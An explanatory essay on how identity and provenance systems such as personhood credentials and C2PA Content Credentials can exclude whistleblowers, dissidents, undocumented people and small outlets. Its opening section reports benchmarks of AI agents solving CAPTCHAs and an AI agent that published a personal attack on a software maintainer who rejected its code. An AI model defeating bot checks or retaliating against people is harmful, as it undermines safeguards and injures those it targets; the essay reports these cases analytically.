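# Who is excluded when online trust depends on verified identity and provenance

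## Why online trust is being tied to proof of identity, and who lacks that proof

Online authentication is how websites, apps and readers check claims about who or what they are dealing with, such as that a customer is the person in a passport photograph, that an account belongs to a human, or that a picture came from a particular newspaper. For about thirty years, most services checked very little of this. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta describes a web where users mostly assumed they were dealing with a human, while each platform had its own defenses against bots. Generative AI has undermined those defenses, and platforms, publishers and governments now ask for stronger proof.

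The proof is usually a credential, a digitally signed statement about a person, organisation, device or file that others can check. An issuer checks someone and signs the credential. A relying service, such as a website or an app, requests the credential and acts on it. This system disadvantages anyone who cannot get a credential or would be endangered by using one, especially anonymous whistleblowers, dissidents, people without official documents, and small news outlets.

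### Why the older signs of trust are failing

The best-known bot test is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easier for people than for software. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three 2025 models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%, while GPT-5 did much worse, largely because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out. Specialised models do even better. For *MirrorCAPTCHA* (2026), researchers identified the puzzles used on 2,095 real websites and trained a small model that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next-best model, by 9.4% on a pass rate weighted by how often visitors would encounter each type of puzzle.

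CAPTCHAs that track how a visitor moves still stop some AI agents. In *Can AI agents fool CAPTCHA tests like humans do?*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight frontier models. The models did worse on cluttered pages, and their performance collapsed when a solution had to include a valid trace of the actions taken. These tests offer limited protection, though, because an attacker who can retry many times doesn't need a high pass rate. CAPTCHAs also turn away people. United Nations University cites a sign-up form whose completion rate rose from 48% to 64% after its owner replaced the CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection.

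Remote document checks have a different weakness, which is that the service sees only a picture of the document. Yurii Nazarenko, who ran the website OnlyFake, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit identification fraud and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. According to SC Media's *Man pleads guilty to operating AI fake ID website OnlyFake*, the site used AI to generate over 10,000 fake passports, driving licences and other papers, which customers received as scans or photographs. Prosecutors said buyers mainly wanted to get past identity checks at financial institutions and cryptocurrency exchanges.

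Seeing and hearing someone online is no longer good evidence of who they are. DiResta recounts how an employee of the engineering company Arup wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of his finance chief and several colleagues. Other impostors have cloned the voices of senior US officials to approach lawmakers.

### The case for authentication

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, trace the problem to two trends. AI-run accounts are getting harder to tell from people, and they are getting cheaper to run in large numbers. Deception online is old, but it used to need human labour, which limited both its quantity and its quality. (DiResta is one of the paper's co-authors, so her essay does not count as independent support for it.)

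The argument for tying online trust to proof of identity is that reviews, petitions, public consultations and impressions of majority opinion all depend on counting people, or at least on assuming that a hundred accounts represent roughly a hundred people. If anyone can run a thousand convincing personas, those counts become meaningless. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many. Hidden identities also let people avoid responsibility. DiResta's example is an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of an open-source software project, after he rejected its code. The person who had set the agent running stayed hidden and never had to answer for the attack.

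Leaving things as they are doesn't protect vulnerable people either. DiResta points out that operators can use large numbers of bots to harass people out of conversations. Dissidents are obvious targets. Readers know a pseudonymous writer mainly by the name she keeps using, so an impostor who posts under it can discredit her or lure her contacts into a trap. A small outlet has few staff to deal with a cloned version of its site. Both could use a way to prove that what they publish really came from them. The documented victims above are a large company and public officials, so this argument is based on how the attacks work, not on measured harm to dissidents or small publishers. It still seems right, because the tools that easily imitate a finance chief can imitate an exiled blogger too.

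Adler and colleagues warn that if no less intrusive system is built first, institutions under pressure from bots may adopt identity systems that link a person's legal name to a complete record of their online activity. This is probably the best argument for building the less intrusive kind, though it only supports designs that actually hide the holder's identity. They also list equal access and free expression among the matters that any such system would have to handle with care.

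### Three kinds of regime

Provenance regimes track where a file, such as a photograph, recording or text, came from and how it has changed since. The leading example is the C2PA standard, whose signed data the public sees under the name Content Credentials. Personhood regimes check whether a real person is behind an account and whether that person has already registered. A personhood credential establishes both without telling the relying service who the person is. Source lists show whether a recognised body vouches for a publisher or other speaker.

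Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others, because a verified human can post a forged photograph and a bot can repost a photograph with a valid digital signature.

Legal identity (which person is this?) and age (is this person old enough?) are further separate questions, but the three regimes often use systems built to answer them. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range, from identity documents to face scans. DiResta notes that many private credential companies start from a driving licence or passport that the user shows once, so supposedly private systems still depend on state identity. Someone without identity documents can therefore fail a check that doesn't appear to require them.

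### Signatures, certificates and trust lists

Nearly all of these systems use the same few parts. Suppose a small newspaper, the *Valley Courier*, wants readers to tell its photographs from fakes.

1. The editor's computer generates two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have.
2. To sign a photograph, the software computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and combines it with the private key. The result is the digital signature.
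3. A reader's app computes the fingerprint afresh and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If anyone has changed even one pixel, the fingerprint differs and the test fails.

A signature alone shows only that the holder of some key signed this exact file. A forger can also generate a key pair and call himself the *Valley Courier*. To guard against this, a certificate authority checks the newspaper's identity and signs a certificate that ties the newspaper's public key to its name. The app carries a trust list of the certificates or authorities it accepts.

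If the *Courier* cannot pay for a certificate, or the authority that issued its certificate is not on the trust list, the app will show an unknown signer even though the signature is mathematically valid. Anyone can produce a valid signature, but the people who issue certificates and maintain trust lists decide whose signatures the app recognises. Even a recognised paper's signature does not show whether the photographer staged the scene.

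Cryptography is also a little less secure than it looked. Adler and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that AI could neither pass as a person offline nor get past state-of-the-art cryptography. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affect any common signature scheme. They described no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. Signed credentials can move to those standards, but a large platform will find that work easier than a four-person newsroom will.

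### Proving something without saying who you are

Identification means establishing who someone is. Authentication means confirming a claim, which need not include the person's name. For example, a forum member who logs in with a password authenticates herself as the account's owner without identifying herself.

Pseudonymity is acting under a lasting name that has no public tie to a legal identity, which lets a writer build a reputation over years. An anonymous speaker has no lasting name to attach a reputation to. How well anonymity protects her depends on the size of the anonymity set, the group of people who could have made the statement. Someone who leaks a memo sent to 4,000 employees is far harder to identify than someone who leaks a memo sent to six.

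It also matters who the person is hidden from. A blogger may be pseudonymous to her readers while the platform holds her phone number and the phone company holds a copy of her passport. Strong cryptography doesn't change this by itself. Estonia's national identity card lets citizens sign contracts online, but Adler and colleagues observe that the system is not designed to conceal which cardholder is acting. Personhood credentials are designed to conceal this. Each service identifies the holder by a separate lasting pseudonym, so it can recognise someone who tries to sign up twice. But nobody can link the holder's use of the credential at one service to its use at another, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. This property is called unlinkability.

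### Five ways to be excluded

A system of credentials can shut someone out in five ways, and these apply to provenance, personhood and source lists alike.

1. The person or organisation cannot enrol. Enrolment is the first step, in which the issuer checks the applicant and grants the credential. People without documents often stop here. So may a small outlet that doesn't meet a list's entry conditions, or a dissident whose only available issuer is the government she opposes.
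2. A check wrongly refuses someone entitled to pass, which is known as a false rejection. Manual labour can wear down fingerprints, for example, until a scanner no longer reads them. People whose papers are thin or inconsistent have the least to fall back on when this happens.
3. The cost is too high. For a poor person the obstacle may be the phone on which the credential has to sit; for a small outlet, the certificate, the software and the staff time.
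4. The person dares not leave a record. This is the whistleblower's and the dissident's problem above all. The digital rights group EFF, which campaigns against age-check laws, adds undocumented and unhoused people, trans and nonbinary people and survivors of abuse to those with good reason to keep their legal and online identities apart.
5. Others distrust the person for lacking the credential. All four groups are exposed to this, including people who never applied for anything: the leaker whose document carries no signature, the outlet that appears on no list.

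Engineers can fix only some of these problems. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can ease the fear of leaving a record, but it doesn't help a person who has no document to enrol with.

Distrust of people without a credential may well grow as the system succeeds, because lacking one looks more unusual as more people carry it. Adler and colleagues count it as a benefit that services could spot deceptive accounts partly because those accounts may lack the credential, but an honest person without one would look the same.

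### How many people lack documents or devices

About 800 million people have no official identification, down from 850 million in 2021 and 1 billion in 2017, according to the latest World Bank count, cited in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026). Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) reports that over half of them are children whose births were never registered, which leaves fewer than 400 million others. Those others are the most likely to face an online identity check today, but the unregistered children will have the same problem when they grow up. Over 2.8 billion people, including 1.8 billion adults, lack access to a digital ID that works online.

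Lacking ID already keeps people off the internet indirectly. Many sites accept a phone number as weak evidence that a user is not a bot, but 155 countries require identification to register a SIM card. In the previous round of the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, nearly 40% of people without ID reported trouble getting a SIM card or mobile service.

The best figures for the United States come from a national survey of adult citizens, which VoteRiders' *Is It Hard to Get an ID?* dates to autumn 2023. *Who Couldn't Verify Their Citizenship and Identity*, from the University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement, uses the survey to estimate that 2.6 million adult citizens, just over 1%, have no government photo ID of any kind, and that nearly 21 million have no unexpired driving licence. The share without a licence varies by race and age. In the Center's *New CDCE Survey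 Shows Millions Lack ID as Voter ID Laws Spread*, 18% of Black and 15% of Hispanic respondents had no licence, as did 30% of Black respondents aged 18 to 29.

The same survey gives a larger figure, 34.5 million, for everyone without a driving licence or state ID card that shows their current name and address. The researchers designed this measure with voting laws in mind. Among people whose licence was out of date in this way, Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement figures show that 96% had the right name and an old address. The address has no obvious use in an online age check, so 34.5 million may be too high for that purpose. The 2.6 million figure is too low for a website open to all residents, because the survey left out non-citizens, including undocumented immigrants.

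Fewer people have smartphones than identity documents. According to the World Bank's *Mobile-Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025), 86% of adults worldwide owned a mobile phone in 2024 but only 68% had a smartphone, so nearly a third of adults could not hold a credential stored in a smartphone app. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, reports that 4.4 billion people, 54% of the world's population, go online with their own smartphone. This share is lower because it counts children and measures use. In low- and middle-income countries, the cheapest internet-enabled handset costs 16% of average monthly income, and 48% for the poorest fifth. Women there are more likely than men to be offline; GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* puts the number of men not using it at 595 million.

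These counts make the situation look somewhat better than it is. Another 710 million people use mobile internet on a device that is not mainly theirs, and only around half of phone owners in low- and middle-income countries protect the phone with a password. Anyone else who picks up such a phone can access a credential stored on it. Eichholtzer, who warns of a "smartphone trap", recommends QR codes on paper and wallets that run from a SIM card or the cloud. The World Bank is supporting an offline, QR-based national ID in Benin.

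## Content Credentials and the risk to people who film abuses

Someone who films police violence may need strangers, and perhaps later a court, to believe the video is real, but may also need to keep the police from learning who filmed it. Content Credentials can help people trust the video while making it harder for the person who filmed it to stay anonymous. WITNESS (2022), a human rights group that has worked with activists' video for three decades, notes that the lives of many activists and citizen journalists depend on the integrity of the images they share.

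WITNESS belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes the standard behind Content Credentials. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are also members. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera that signs its own pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and C2PA now has more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications.

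### One protest video, from phone to platform

In its public explainer, C2PA imagines a human rights defender who films police violence at a protest and sends the footage to a human rights organisation. This section calls her Mara and assumes that her phone's camera app supports C2PA's standard.

1. When Mara stops recording, the app writes a set of statements about the clip, called assertions. They can cover the model of phone, the time, the place, and whether a camera or an AI system produced the clip.
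2. The app computes hashes of the video data.
3. The app lists a hash of every assertion in a single record, called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. The matching certificate identifies the app or the device, not Mara. An outside timestamp service can add its own signature to show when the app signed.
4. The app packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest and normally embeds the manifest in the video file.

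Software later verifies all this, using a trust list that C2PA manages. If everything fits, the viewer sees a badge and can read the recorded details, such as the device, the date and any edits. Like any valid signature, the badge doesn't prove that the contents are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) gives the example of a validly signed manifest that lists a person as the creator of an AI-generated picture. C2PA's explainer also states that the badge doesn't prove truth, but it describes the badge as a sign that the file is "authentic", which many viewers will take to mean more than it does.

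The human rights organisation now trims the clip and blurs the faces of bystanders. Editing software that supports the standard keeps the original manifest and adds a new one that lists the edits. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* describes a demonstration in which Adobe Premiere included the credentials of all the source files in the finished video. Software without this support either changes the video without updating the manifest, so the hashes no longer match, or drops the manifest.

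*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip the manifest, so most copies lose it. The organisation can still check Mara's original file, but people who come across the clip on social media will probably see no credential, just as they would with an unsigned forgery.

### Version 2.0: the tool signs and the name becomes optional

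Before 2024, the C2PA standard tied trust to the signer's identity. The signer could be a person or a device, and could be pseudonymous or completely anonymous. A tool could sign on behalf of a named individual or organisation without being on any trust list.

Since version 2.0, only hardware and software can sign a claim, and checkers trust a tool's signature only if its certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. The standard's own assertions can no longer contain explicit personal information (C2PA, 2024).

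People and organisations who want their names on a file can add an identity assertion, under rules written by a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). According to CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024), the holder of a credential uses the assertion to prove control of a digital identity and document their role in making the file. Because the assertion is optional, Mara's clip could carry her camera app's signature and nothing about her, and a newspaper that republishes it could add its own name.

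This is an improvement for Mara, because she can show that a recognised camera app recorded the clip without saying who held the phone. It is less helpful to a small outlet or a blogger who wants to sign independently. C2PA acknowledges in its guidance on harms that individuals and smaller organisations may face higher barriers since version 2.0. A blogger can still generate her own certificate, which Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, lists as the simplest way to sign under a pseudonym. But her readers would have to get the certificate from somewhere they already trust, such as her website, and a standard checker would not recognise her as a trusted signer.

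### What a manifest without a name still reveals

A time, a place and a phone model can identify a person even without a name. If someone filmed from a third-floor window at 4.10 p.m., the police may need only a list of the building's tenants to work out who it was.

The certificate is a less obvious risk. If Mara's phone signs the protest clip and a holiday photograph with the same certificate, and she has posted the photograph under her own name, anyone can link the clip to her. The authority that issued the certificate can recognise it too. Paquin calls the standard's certificate format "inescapably linkable" for this reason. Adding a more private credential elsewhere in the manifest doesn't help, because the tool's own signature stays in the file.

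A manifest can also expose people other than the one filming. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, includes a camera example in which the manifest contains a thumbnail of the picture. An editor who blurs a bystander's face but keeps the original's manifest could leave a small unblurred version inside the file. The thumbnail might be too small to identify anyone, but an organisation publishing protest footage would be wise to check.

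Signing a video or checking its credentials can also leave traces on other people's computers. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes WITNESS on this risk. An app that contacts a server for a timestamp, a certificate check or storage may create a record of which device signed a file, where and when. Depending on the software, checking a suspicious video may send a request that links the viewer's internet address to it. WITNESS adds that the standard has no consent mechanism or opt-out for these requests.

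### Redaction, and how a watermark can undo it

Suppose the manifest includes the GPS position of Mara's window. If the human rights organisation just deletes it, a checker will report tampering. C2PA allows redaction by signing only the claim, which contains a hash of each assertion. Editing software can delete the location assertion, leave the signed claim unchanged, and add a new manifest that declares the deletion. The checker then accepts the missing assertion as a redaction. If the video itself is unchanged, the new manifest can be what C2PA calls an update manifest. Software makers can also encrypt an assertion so that only people with the key can read it.

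Some types of assertion cannot be redacted, as Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon point out in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a World Privacy Forum technical review whose research ended in June 2025. The certificate also stays, because nobody could check the signature without it. Redacting one file doesn't change the copies Mara has already sent or a manifest her app has stored online.

Online storage exists because platforms often strip manifests. Before Mara shares the clip, her app can hide an identifier in the video as an invisible watermark and put a copy of the manifest in a searchable database. If a platform later strips the manifest, checking software reads the watermark and fetches the copy. Software can also find the copy without altering the video, by computing a fingerprint from how the video looks or sounds and searching the database for a close match.

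In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) say that combining a signed manifest with a watermark is one of the most promising ways to reach a high-confidence result. They don't think fingerprints can provide that confidence, although investigators may find them useful. Close matches can be wrong. In its assessment of harms, C2PA (2024) describes a search with a thumbnail that returns another file's manifest. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* reports that attackers can design a fake to inherit a genuine file's history. C2PA recommends that a human confirm each match.

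A correct match is the bigger danger for Mara, because if the database holds the manifest from before the redaction, anyone who can search it with the published clip may recover the location that the organisation deleted. C2PA acknowledges this risk and recommends that watermark look-up be optional, that apps explain the trade-off, and that people be able to redact or delete what the database holds. These are recommendations to software makers, and they help only if Mara knows that her app stored a copy. An app for human rights work could avoid the problem by storing nothing in the database until someone has removed the sensitive details.

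### The WITNESS scenarios

On 8 July 2026, WITNESS launched *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* at a meeting in Geneva. The report is built around seven invented but technically plausible scenarios in which someone misuses the system. WITNESS still supports provenance. Jacobo Castellanos, who presented the report, called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust", according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*.

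In the scenario that Techdirt quotes most fully, a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, the software attaches these details to every file she exports, using an identity assertion, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad, intending to stay anonymous, but the file includes her name.

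C2PA could fairly answer that such software ignores its guidance, which tells makers to let creators opt in and preview what a manifest will contain. But World Privacy Forum warns that products may override this kind of guidance. Nobody appears well placed to stop this, since the security researchers cited below say C2PA certifies products largely on what their makers report.

The scenario about an organisation documenting war crimes is more worrying, because the organisation makes no comparable mistake. It keeps its name off footage from a conflict zone to protect its staff, but signs openly in safer regions because tribunals and monitoring bodies value its reputation. Both sets of files carry the same software tool's signature. A hostile government compares them and can identify the organisation, because few groups in the conflict zone use that tool and the government already knows something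 about where the organisation works. A widely used camera app would give much better cover than specialised human rights software, even if the app handled personal data less carefully.

In one of the other scenarios, a state passes a law against disinformation and uses the identity data in a reporter's tools to find her after she exposes official wrongdoing. In another, a local newsroom publishes through a foreign partner to hide its role, but the credentials reveal the newsroom's involvement. In a third, an anonymous video maker's precautions fail. Marks & Clerk, which advises companies on the EU's transparency rules, also describes a story in which someone loses the chance to verify online content because a government considers them ideologically unsuitable.

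These cases illustrate what an attacker would need, which in the war crimes story is only public records and patience. WITNESS invented the cases, so they aren't evidence of how often such attacks happen.

### Who C2PA expects to leave out

C2PA's June 2024 harms assessment rates each possible harm by severity, scale, likelihood, frequency, and disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups. A task force chose the ratings after consulting experts and communities that might suffer the harms. The ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements, but they come from the standard's own sponsors, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harms.

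C2PA gave three potential harms its highest rating, "high", on all five scales. The first is that larger media could adopt the tools while smaller outlets and citizen journalists can't, leading the public to trust the two groups differently. The second is that audiences could dismiss genuine videos from people who cannot use C2PA devices or prefer not to. The third is harm to people with older phones or restricted internet access.

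The assessment lists several other ways to be left out. Specialised tools that serve a particular community may have trouble getting onto the trust list. Since version 2.0, exclusion from the list mostly means that a tool has no recognised certificate, so its users cannot produce a trusted manifest, though the assessment does not discuss people without certificates as a group. Some people, including activists, cannot afford licensed software, and C2PA expects that signing will not work in pirated copies.

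C2PA's main reply is that its specifications are open, free of royalties and voluntary, so anyone can build a tool for a neglected group. That is true of the code, but a tool also needs a recognised certificate. (The costs for publishers come up again with verified news lists.)

C2PA is less clear about how to treat files without credentials. In its harms guidance, it says that a missing credential is no reason to distrust a file and that some creators have legitimate reasons to avoid the tools. Yet in its public explainer, it poses the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials and answers "Maybe," before adding that it does not want a two-tier system. World Privacy Forum concluded that a missing credential can lower the trust that C2PA-based systems assign to a file. The next section takes up the empirical question of how much it affects human readers.

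### Designs that hide the photographer

Google's Pixel 10 phones partly address the certificate problem by using a new certificate for every photograph, as Paquin describes, so viewers cannot link two pictures by comparing certificates. The issuer can still recognise each certificate, and it may be able to name the photographer, depending on what it recorded when it issued the certificate. Viewers cannot check what it recorded.

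Paquin, who also co-wrote the Microsoft report, has built prototypes of two designs that would hide the signer from the issuer too. The first uses BBS, a signature method that lets someone prove selected facts from a credential without showing the rest. For example, a photographer could prove that she belongs to Reuters' network without readers or Reuters being able to tell which member she is. The second starts with an ordinary C2PA signature. Software then replaces the identifying parts of the certificate with a zero-knowledge proof that the certificate was valid and came from a trusted authority.

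Sam Ryan's *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) proposes a different system, in which the camera sends a hash of each picture to a public register run by journalism and press freedom organisations. The camera also sends an encrypted token derived from tiny manufacturing flaws in its sensor. The manufacturer decrypts the token and confirms that it came from a real camera, but never receives the hash. The register holds the hash but doesn't identify the camera that took the picture. Cameras share encryption keys in groups of more than 1,000, so the key alone doesn't identify a device. Connecting a camera to a picture would require access to several separate systems.

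| Design | Who could still link a photo to a device | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One certificate per photo (Pixel 10) | The issuer | A phone with secure key storage and a steady supply of certificates |
| BBS signatures | Neither viewers nor the issuer, from the signature alone | A change to the C2PA standard, and devices and checkers that support BBS |
| Zero-knowledge proof over an ordinary certificate | Neither viewers nor the issuer, from the published file | An ordinary signed original, software to convert it, and updated checkers |
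| Birthmark | Someone with access to several of its systems at once | A secure chip, factory data on each sensor, and the manufacturer's cooperation |

All four hide only the signer. A GPS position or a recognisable street is just as revealing as before.

Zero-knowledge proofs give the strongest protection here, but they need a lot of computation. Ryan (2026) estimates in *Semantic Non-Assembly* that a proof takes seconds to minutes on the kind of chip found in cameras. This matters less for Paquin's second design, because a laptop can create the proof after the camera has signed. Until then, however, the camera holds an identifiable original, which could be disastrous for Mara if the police stop her on the way home.

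Ryan's system also has drawbacks. He tested it on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, with a camera sensor attached, so it still needs manufacturers to adopt it. The exact hash of a picture changes when a platform recompresses it, so finding a match requires the original or a registered version of the new copy. *Semantic Non-Assembly* also includes an optional way to look up a device under legal process. Mara probably shouldn't accept that, though a human rights group in a country with independent courts might.

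Even with better privacy, cameras still need secure hardware. If a camera keeps its key in ordinary memory, an attacker can extract it and sign forgeries. Young and colleagues therefore conclude that pictures signed by a conventional offline camera can't give a high-confidence result unless the camera has a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that protects the key. They suggest that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, or at least clearly mark the rest. Version 2.3 of the standard supports this by giving certificates different security levels.

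That makes sense as a defence against forgery, but it would disadvantage people with cheap or old phones. If Mara's phone lacks the right hardware, a checker might show her genuine signature as less reliable or leave it out. The Microsoft researchers recognise the general danger and call for more work on how to display results so that the public doesn't dismiss authentic files.

### False locations, altered dates and expired credentials

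People who accept these risks should at least get reliable evidence in return, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that they often don't. The team, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the forensics company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency, tested versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and several checking tools.

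They changed the GPS position in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified checker displayed the false location without warning. The phone had stored the position in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover, which the standard allows so that people can remove sensitive details later. Someone who wanted to discredit Mara could do the same to make her genuine picture appear to come from another city.

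Attackers can also change the date. An outside timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it with another. The researchers found checkers that displayed the altered date as if it were original.

Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one Adobe checker still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. Stricter checks would catch the forgery, but they could also cast doubt on genuine photographs signed with the same certificate.

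Old evidence may stop passing verification. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot project passed the checks in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. C2PA designed its timestamps to keep a manifest checkable indefinitely, but that did not happen here. This matters a great deal for human rights cases, which can take many years to reach court.

The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. The Pixel 10 Pro and C2PA version 2.3 include some of the changes they suggested, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns. I think signed footage may still be useful to an organisation that receives the original directly from someone it trusts, because it has other ways to check the story, but a badge alone is much weaker evidence.

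Two of the weaknesses come from attempts to protect privacy. C2PA leaves location data outside the hash, and it makes checking for revoked certificates optional because the only method it permits is to ask a server about one certificate at a time, which reveals the certificate being checked. Golaszewski and colleagues prefer a downloadable list of all revoked certificates, which would avoid this problem, but the standard currently forbids such lists. They also propose extra signatures so that people can redact details without leaving parts of the file open to secret changes. Both proposals would improve security without reducing privacy.

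### Provenance laws in California and the European Union

California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, takes effect in three stages. Since 2 August 2026, large providers of generative AI have had to embed hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems create. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for standard provenance data and let users inspect it. For cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028, manufacturers must let users choose whether to embed provenance data in what they record, with the feature on by default.

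None of these duties requires a person's name. The camera rule covers the manufacturer, the device model and the time and date. The law also separates "system" provenance data from "personal" provenance data, which includes device information that someone could reasonably connect to a particular user. AI companies must offer a public detection tool, and that tool may not display personal provenance data.

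The platform rule could still remove some accidental protection, because uploading footage now often strips out a name that the filmmaker didn't know was there. From 2027, large platforms must not knowingly strip system provenance data or digital signatures if they can technically avoid it. They may still remove personal details, but will have to do so selectively, which is harder than deleting the entire manifest.

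The EU AI Act's transparency rules took effect at the beginning of August 2026, as Marks & Clerk notes. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, but it doesn't require the user's identity. The marking duty doesn't apply to ordinary camera footage, so Mara's unaltered clip wouldn't need a mark.

Neither law makes identity compulsory, but a government that wanted to do so would have little technical work left. WITNESS, as quoted by Techdirt, notes that the C2PA specification permits mandatory identity assertions because some organisations have legitimate uses for them. A state could therefore require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry a trusted credential, without any change to the standard. C2PA rates the likelihood of laws that misuse the system to enforce journalists' identities as "moderate"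 and the severity as "high". It proposes to lobby for better legislation and monitor whether products follow its principles, but neither would stop a government determined to find the person behind a video.

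## How audiences treat unsigned and unlabelled content

C2PA tells people not to distrust a file just because it lacks a credential. But the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, predicts that audiences will come to expect provenance information as it spreads. Content without it "may increasingly be treated with suspicion", IPTC (2026) writes in its FAQ for publishers on Content Credentials.

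In another answer, about credentials that get lost in processing, the IPTC similarly hopes that a missing credential will become enough of a signal that content might not be trustworthy. But it acknowledges that many tools and platforms have legitimate reasons to remove credentials. LinkedIn puts an icon on signed pictures but strips the credential from the copy it displays, so a reader who saves the picture gets an unsigned file.

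### How other people's credentials change the odds

Readers don't have to be prejudiced to become suspicious of unsigned content. The suspicion can follow from Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Let c be the share of genuine items that carry credentials, and f the share of fakes that do. A genuine item lacks a credential with probability 1 − c, and a fake lacks one with probability 1 − f. A reader who finds no credential should therefore multiply the odds that the item is genuine by:

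(1 − c) / (1 − f)

If 800 of 1,000 pictures are genuine, a reader who knows nothing else gives each one an 80% chance of being genuine. If 10% of the genuine pictures and none of the fakes have credentials, 720 genuine pictures and 200 fakes are unsigned, so an unsigned picture has a 78% chance of being genuine. If 90% of the genuine pictures have credentials, only 80 genuine pictures and the same 200 fakes are unsigned, and the chance drops to 29%.

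| Genuine items with credentials (c) | Fakes with credentials (f) | Chance that an unsigned item is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 78% |
| 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 90% | 0% | 29% |
| 90% | 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 0% | 50% | 89% |

Most of the fall comes after the majority has adopted credentials. At present, a missing credential should mean very little, because platforms strip so many of them and, according to the IPTC, most readers see them only if they install a browser plug-in. This could change in January 2027, when California starts requiring large platforms to let users inspect provenance data.

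Some fakes also carry credentials. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials to the images their AI systems generate, identifying them as AI-made. If someone passes off one of these images as a photograph and leaves the credential in place, there is one fewer fake among the unsigned pictures, but a careful forger will remove the credential.

As more pictures are signed, readers have more reason to doubt unsigned ones, which is unfair to people who can never sign. When adoption reaches 90%, 80 genuine pictures are still unsigned, and someone with an old phone may have taken one of them. She was just as honest when adoption was 10%, and the only change since then is that 640 other genuine pictures have acquired credentials. A reader who doubts her picture is mistaken, even though the doubt is justified for unsigned pictures in general.

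A reader who knew that a source had no way of signing would learn nothing from the missing credential, and could go back to the original 80%. But the source would have to explain why she can't sign. For a whistleblower, that explanation could make her easier to identify, and a forger could give the same explanation.

The IPTC suggests that people in danger go through an intermediary. A creator proves her identity privately to a news organisation, which removes any credentials already on the file and signs it under its own name. Her picture would then carry a signature without exposing her, as long as she can find an organisation she trusts that has a recognised credential.

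### What provenance labels do for the outlets that show them

The formula describes how an ideal reasoner would respond, but real readers may respond quite differently. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments on Content Credentials, reported in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*. In autumn 2024 they showed 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway six previews of news articles, three from an outlet that ranks high in national trust surveys and three from one that ranks low (in Britain, the BBC and The Sun). Each picture had either nothing beneath it, a Content Credentials logo, a label with the source, date and place, or a full panel that also described edits and how the outlet had verified the picture.

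Participants then rated their general trust in information from each outlet on a seven-point scale. Compared with no label, the logo raised trust by 0.13 points, the medium label by 0.29 and the full panel by 0.50. In the United States, the logo alone had no effect. Low-trust outlets gained about 0.05 points more than others for each step up in detail, though they started about a full point lower.

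That is encouraging for outlets with a poor reputation, but The Sun and HuffPost are large and famous. The labels improved ratings of the pictures slightly more among people who already used the outlet, so an unknown newspaper might benefit less. The researchers also had to invent some of the details in the labels because the real ones weren't public. Participants couldn't check these details, but their trust still rose, so a dishonest outlet with convincing labels might benefit about as much.

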